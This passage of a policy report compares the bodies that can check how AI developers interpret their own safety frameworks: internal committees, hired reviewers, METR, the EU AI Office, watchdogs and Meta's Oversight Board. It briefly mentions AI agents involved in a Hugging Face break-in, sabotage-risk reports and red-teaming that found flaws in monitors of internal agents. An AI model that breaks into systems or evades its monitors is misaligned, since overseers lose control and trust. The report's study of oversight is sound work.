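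From July to December 2025, Anthropic banned about 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about one for every 30 appeals. The low rate could mean that nearly all the bans were right or that the team rarely changes its mind. The totals do not separate clear violations, such as fraud, from disputes over an unclear rule. Few banned users appealed, and many of the bans may have hit automated accounts whose owners opened new ones. If 1% of the bans were mistaken, 14,500 accounts would have been wrongly closed, more than eight times the number restored.

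A customer who loses an appeal could go to court. Customers accept a usage policy as part of a contract, so a judge might apply *contra proferentem* and read an unclear term against the developer that wrote it. But Anthropic reserves the right to suspend anyone it suspects "may have violated" the policy. A customer who proved that "needless" did not cover their conduct would still have to show that Anthropic had no right to act on its suspicion. American contract law requires companies to use such discretion in good faith, which protects customers from an invented suspicion but not from an honest mistake.

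## Who checks the reading, and how independent they are

At Anthropic, the team that designs the monitoring also hears appeals from the customers it bans. Safety frameworks have a similar weakness, because the company that wrote an unclear rule also decides what it requires and bears the burden of a strict reading. To judge anyone who might check that decision, it helps to ask whether they can see the internal evidence, who pays or appoints them, whether they can overrule the company, and whether they act before or after the decision.

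Suppose the nuclear operator decides that its promise to repair pumps "promptly" allows three weeks. A journalist can object that three weeks is a long time, but cannot find out whether the engineers once agreed on two days. A consultant with access to the engineers' emails can, but she may be reluctant to criticise an operator she hopes will hire her again. Even if she concludes that the reading is wrong, the operator may be free to ignore her. If she reports after the pump has failed, her findings can only affect later repairs.

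Possible checks on AI developers include their own committees, outside researchers they invite in, and watchdogs that see only public documents. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, has legal powers. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, has years of experience telling a technology company what its own rules mean, though it does not deal with frontier safety.

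| | Sees internal evidence? | Who pays or appoints it? | Can it overrule the company? | When does it act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group** | Yes | OpenAI's leadership | Only on whether the framework covers a model | Before deployment |
| **Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer** | Yes | Anthropic | Makes the company's reading | Before deployment |
| **Hired compliance reviewer** | What the company shares | The company | No | Usually after |
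| **METR at OpenAI, August 2026** | Some, for six days | OpenAI let it in but did not pay | No | After |
| **European AI Office** | Can demand it | The European Union | Yes, subject to the courts | At release or later |
| **Watchdogs** | No | Mostly donors | No | After |
| **Meta's Oversight Board** | Some, for each case | A trust that Meta funds | Yes, on individual cases | After |

### Inside the company

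OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model. On safeguards, the group only makes recommendations, which the chief executive or a designee can reject. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that leadership may decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs.

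Everyone in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex accepted that the framework covered the model, but they disagreed about whether one of the framework's rules required misalignment safeguards. The framework does not name anyone to settle what a rule means, so in practice the question probably falls to leadership.

The group is well placed to check a reading because it receives the test results and the safeguards report before deployment and can ask for more tests. But its members are OpenAI leaders, so they share the company's stake in a launch. The board's Safety and Security Committee is further removed from that stake. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision. Under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's Attorney General when it restructured in October 2025, the committee can also halt a release that the framework's thresholds would permit. However, it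 relies largely on management to tell it when a rule's meaning is in doubt, so it may never hear of a loose reading that staff consider obvious.

At Anthropic, one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the judgement calls on what the policy means, approves deployment decisions, and receives reports of violations. An employee who thinks the officer has misread a clause might therefore have to complain to the officer.

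Anthropic's staff can report anonymously and can choose a recipient who does not work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not. In February 2026 Anthropic also gave staff a way to ask informally about a possible violation, which suits doubts about an unclear rule better than a formal accusation does.

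Outsiders cannot tell how well these channels work. AIWI, a group that campaigns for whistleblowers, wants companies to track how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous and how often people who report suffer retaliation. It hopes Anthropic will publish such figures. Under its policy, Anthropic must tell the board promptly about a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, but it only "may" tell the public.

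### Reviewers whom the company hires

Homewood and colleagues worked out how an AI developer could commission a third-party compliance review of its own framework. They expect staff who know that someone will check to follow the framework more carefully, and they note that employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. A review would also give competitors better evidence of what the developer does, which is useful because some developers, including OpenAI, judge acceptable risk partly by what their rivals do.

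The main difficulty is finding a reviewer with the right skills. The four largest accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews and keep secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research understand the models, but had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote in 2025. A developer could hire one of each, but this would complicate the contracts and cause some confusion over who is responsible for the result. Homewood and colleagues describe three levels of ambition for these reviews.

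| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer** | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI evaluator | Accounting firm and subject experts |
| **Evidence** | Mainly public documents, organisation charts and board papers | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations, system logs and the models |
| **What the public learns** | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
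| **Effect of noncompliance** | No delay | Some actions wait for a few key areas | Some actions wait for all key areas |
| **Timing** | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A minimalist review would do little to test a reading that favours the company. Board papers might show that the company had approved a release, but they would probably not show that its engineers had understood the rule differently a year earlier.

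Even a comprehensive reviewer has to turn vague commitments into something testable. One method is to list controls, which are specific measures the reviewer can check. For a promise to keep a model's safety case accurate after release, the controls might include naming two people to monitor it and reviewing the threats every quarter. The reviewer then tests a random selection of them.

Under this method, the developer or a firm it hires interprets the framework when it writes the list of controls, before the review begins. OpenAI could have turned its disputed rule into a control requiring misalignment safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. If the reviewer had then accepted OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, the model would have passed, and the reviewer would have certified OpenAI's reading without considering the other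 reading.

Reviewers can avoid this by grading the framework's own words, but the result depends on how they read those words. Homewood and colleagues also suggest that reviewers point out which commitments need a more precise definition, or report that they cannot determine compliance. That is the best option for a truly ambiguous rule, because it shows the report's readers that there is a choice between readings.

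A reviewer paid by the company has a reason to be generous. Homewood and colleagues recognise that auditors want to keep large clients, and recommend choosing one that sells the company no other services. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who chooses and pays the auditor matters a great deal. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors for their mandatory pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors at random to about half of 473 plants, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants went on to pollute less.

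The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. It is also easier to re-measure pollution than to check an interpretation of "sufficiently minimize". Still, no AI developer has accepted anything like the Gujarat system. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the White House accord of September 2026 does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe one method of testing.

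### The reviews that Anthropic and G42 promised

By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews of their frameworks. Neither appears to have published one. AIWI mentions figures that Anthropic shared during a review of its Responsible Scaling Policy with METR, so at least one review may have taken place. But METR's *Updates*, which lists its publications up to November 2026, contains no compliance review of either company.

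Anthropic's policy still promises a third-party review about once a year. The review covers the "main procedural commitments" but not "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that the Responsible Scaling Officer had made a judgement call on an unclear clause, as the policy allows, without asking whether the call was right.

METR has instead published several reviews of the arguments in Anthropic's risk reports. These are closer to adequacy reviews. In March 2026 METR (2026) examined an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and then a revised version that Anthropic sent about three weeks later. For an earlier pilot, METR had also received written answers and interviewed key employees. METR saw far more than outsiders normally do, but the public cannot check all of that evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated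 R&D" section* states that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

Such a review can expose a disagreement about a threshold, as METR's did in November over automated AI research, but METR could not make Anthropic change its conclusion.

Under Anthropic's policy, the reviews also come only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved a risk report and any resulting deployment plans. The report then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic writes that it will try to have the outside review finished before the board and the Trust conduct theirs. A full review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public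 version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important, or if the Trust asks for one.

Under the policy, the Trust has had to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer since April 2026, and neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

### What METR could see at OpenAI and Anthropic

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which involved a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, and Greenblatt worked for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI did not pay for the work, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

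Because the investigators could study the agents' reasoning, they could correct the guess that 15 attorneys general had made about the agents' motive. They also stated that they had marked any redaction by OpenAI that was important to their conclusions. Readers learn far more from that statement than from an unexplained gap in a company's own report.

But six days was little time to review the more than 70,000 messages the agents had exchanged. Even if all three investigators had worked every day, each would have had to read nearly 3,900 messages a day to finish. About 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, according to noze, so even a reviewer with access to the records cannot assume they are genuine. The Decoder reports that METR itself had estimated that a full investigation, including identifying which training runs had caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

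The investigators studied what the agents did and why. They did not set out to decide whether OpenAI had followed its framework, so they did not answer the Midas Project's question about where the required safeguards were.

Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it gave six METR staff company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly if it considers a redaction unjustified. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

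These terms are better than they might have been, since Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic's staff may also talk to METR as they would to a colleague, whereas OpenAI restricts its employees' contact with Apollo's evaluators. But METR cannot see customer data, details of model architecture or legally privileged information, so it could not read any advice from Anthropic's lawyers on what an unclear clause requires.

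According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic believes that outside evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. It does not ask that they be able to overrule the company, or that they finish their evaluation before a model's release. Anthropic also compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because a government appoints bank examiners and can act on what they find.

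The number of reviewers also matters. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He still preferred the arrangement to none, but expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. Even a much larger team can miss a change in how a company measures itself against its own limits. In 2012 the US regulator of national banks had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan, and they did not challenge the new model that halved the measured risk of the London Whale's portfolio.

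### Whether outsiders know enough and can keep secrets

Most accountants and lawyers don't understand frontier models well enough to second-guess the people who built them, and developers can object to outside review on those grounds. The objection is weaker for specialist evaluators. In 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents, and one researcher each from METR and Redwood did the same at OpenAI. In both cases they found vulnerabilities that were new to the company or to the researchers themselves.

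Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information, which makes their results less rigorous. Developers who impose these limits are partly responsible when an evaluator's understanding is shallow, and cannot fairly criticise the evaluator for it.

The worry about leaks is better founded. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend that developers record which files a reviewer opens, divide access among several people and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. METR takes advice from outside security experts and tests its own security at least once a year, but it still had two notable incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically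 probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Developers already accept some of the security risk of outside review when it suits them. Anthropic has an outside certificate for its information security, and OpenAI has promised independent security audits, even though such auditors learn where a company's defences are weak. A review can also reduce the risk of theft by finding flaws that the company can then fix.

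Trade secrets are harder to handle, because the information a company most wants to protect may be what a reviewer needs to judge a model's risk. The usual solution is to show the reviewer the secret and let them publish only their conclusion. This works if readers trust the reviewer and know that the published review leaves something out. It does not help when the company also withholds the secret from the reviewer, as Anthropic does with its model architecture.

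### Supervisors with legal powers

The European AI Office can check developers without being invited. It acts for the European Commission, which has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market, or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

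The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, each signatory writes its own safety framework, gives the Office an unredacted copy, and normally submits a report on a new model by the time the model reaches the European market. At least once a year, the signatory must also assess whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. The company still interprets its own commitments first, but the Office can ask for the evidence and disagree.

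The Office may find little to enforce in those words. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written for both the European Code and California's law, leaves out the disputed rule on misalignment safeguards. The Code is also vague in places. Charnock and colleagues note that it calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means in practice, and they propose common terms for types of access. The Office could reduce such doubts by following the example of the US nuclear regulator, which refuses to approve operators' own interpretations but answers questions in writing about what a limit means.

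Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and as later amended it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office to supervise them in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, and lets the Attorney General seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As of early December 2026, New York could not yet use the act to challenge a developer's reading.

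Public bodies without such powers can still produce evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's test of Astra supported OpenAI's reading of the Critical threshold, but the test took place after the release, and the institute could not have ordered OpenAI to act if it had disagreed.

### Watchdogs and scorecards

Watchdogs are the most independent of the company, but they have the least access to it. The Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex soon after the release and didn't need anyone's permission to do so, but it had to base its argument on the framework and the system card. It could not see what OpenAI's staff meant by the rule when they wrote it.

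In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight commitments the companies had made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, which covered subjects such as safety testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. They turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and gave points for what each company had publicly disclosed about its behaviour. OpenAI came first with 83%, while the average was a little over 50%. Companies did worst on the promise to protect model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

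A zero on this rubric means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it. A developer may protect its weights well without disclosing how, and secrecy is easier to defend for security than for most subjects. OpenAI's 83% likewise reflects how much it disclosed more than what it did. The researchers reasonably concluded that companies making public commitments should also disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can verify.

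The rubric is also useful because the researchers had to decide what each vague promise required in order to award points, and they published their decisions. A company that disagrees can say so, and readers can compare the two interpretations. Outsiders can't make that comparison if a hired reviewer makes the same decisions in a confidential report.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade developers. In the two sets of grades it published in 2025, no company got better than a C+. The grades reflect both whether a company kept its promises and whether those promises were adequate, so a company could lose marks for a weak promise that it had kept.

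### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up the Oversight Board in 2020 and pays for it through a trust, so it cannot withdraw the money when it dislikes a decision. The Board's members come from outside the company. They apply Meta's own rules and values, together with human rights standards, to decide whether Meta was right to remove a post or leave it up. Meta must carry out the decision unless doing so would break the law.

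The Board has rejected Meta's readings. In January 2021 Facebook suspended Donald Trump "indefinitely" after the attack on the US Capitol. The Board agreed that Facebook had good reason to suspend him, but found that the company's rules did not include indefinite suspension as a penalty. It gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty that fitted its rules, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension.

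The Board overturned Meta's original decision in about three-quarters of the cases it decided in 2022 and around 90% in 2023. It chose a small number of difficult or important cases from the appeals users sent it, about 1.3 million in 2022, so these rates don't show how often Meta is wrong overall. Since 2023 the Board has also issued short decisions in cases where Meta admitted its mistake once the Board took an interest, which pushes the rate up. The reversals show that a body funded by a company can regularly rule against it, at least when the company cannot easily remove the members or withdraw the money.

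An AI developer could create a similar body to interpret its safety framework, but that body would have to work faster. Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post months later with limited harm, but a developer cannot undo the damage from a model it released or used internally without the safeguards its framework required. The body would therefore need to see the evidence and rule before the developer's decision took effect, at least on disputed thresholds.

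The Board's remit is also narrow. Its decisions bind Meta only on the case at hand and, where feasible, on identical posts. Meta must respond publicly to the Board's broader recommendations but can reject them. Above all, Meta controls the rules. In January 2025 it loosened its policy on hateful conduct and announced the end of its US fact-checking programme. That April the Board criticised Meta for making the changes hastily and without its usual procedure, but could not restore the old rules.
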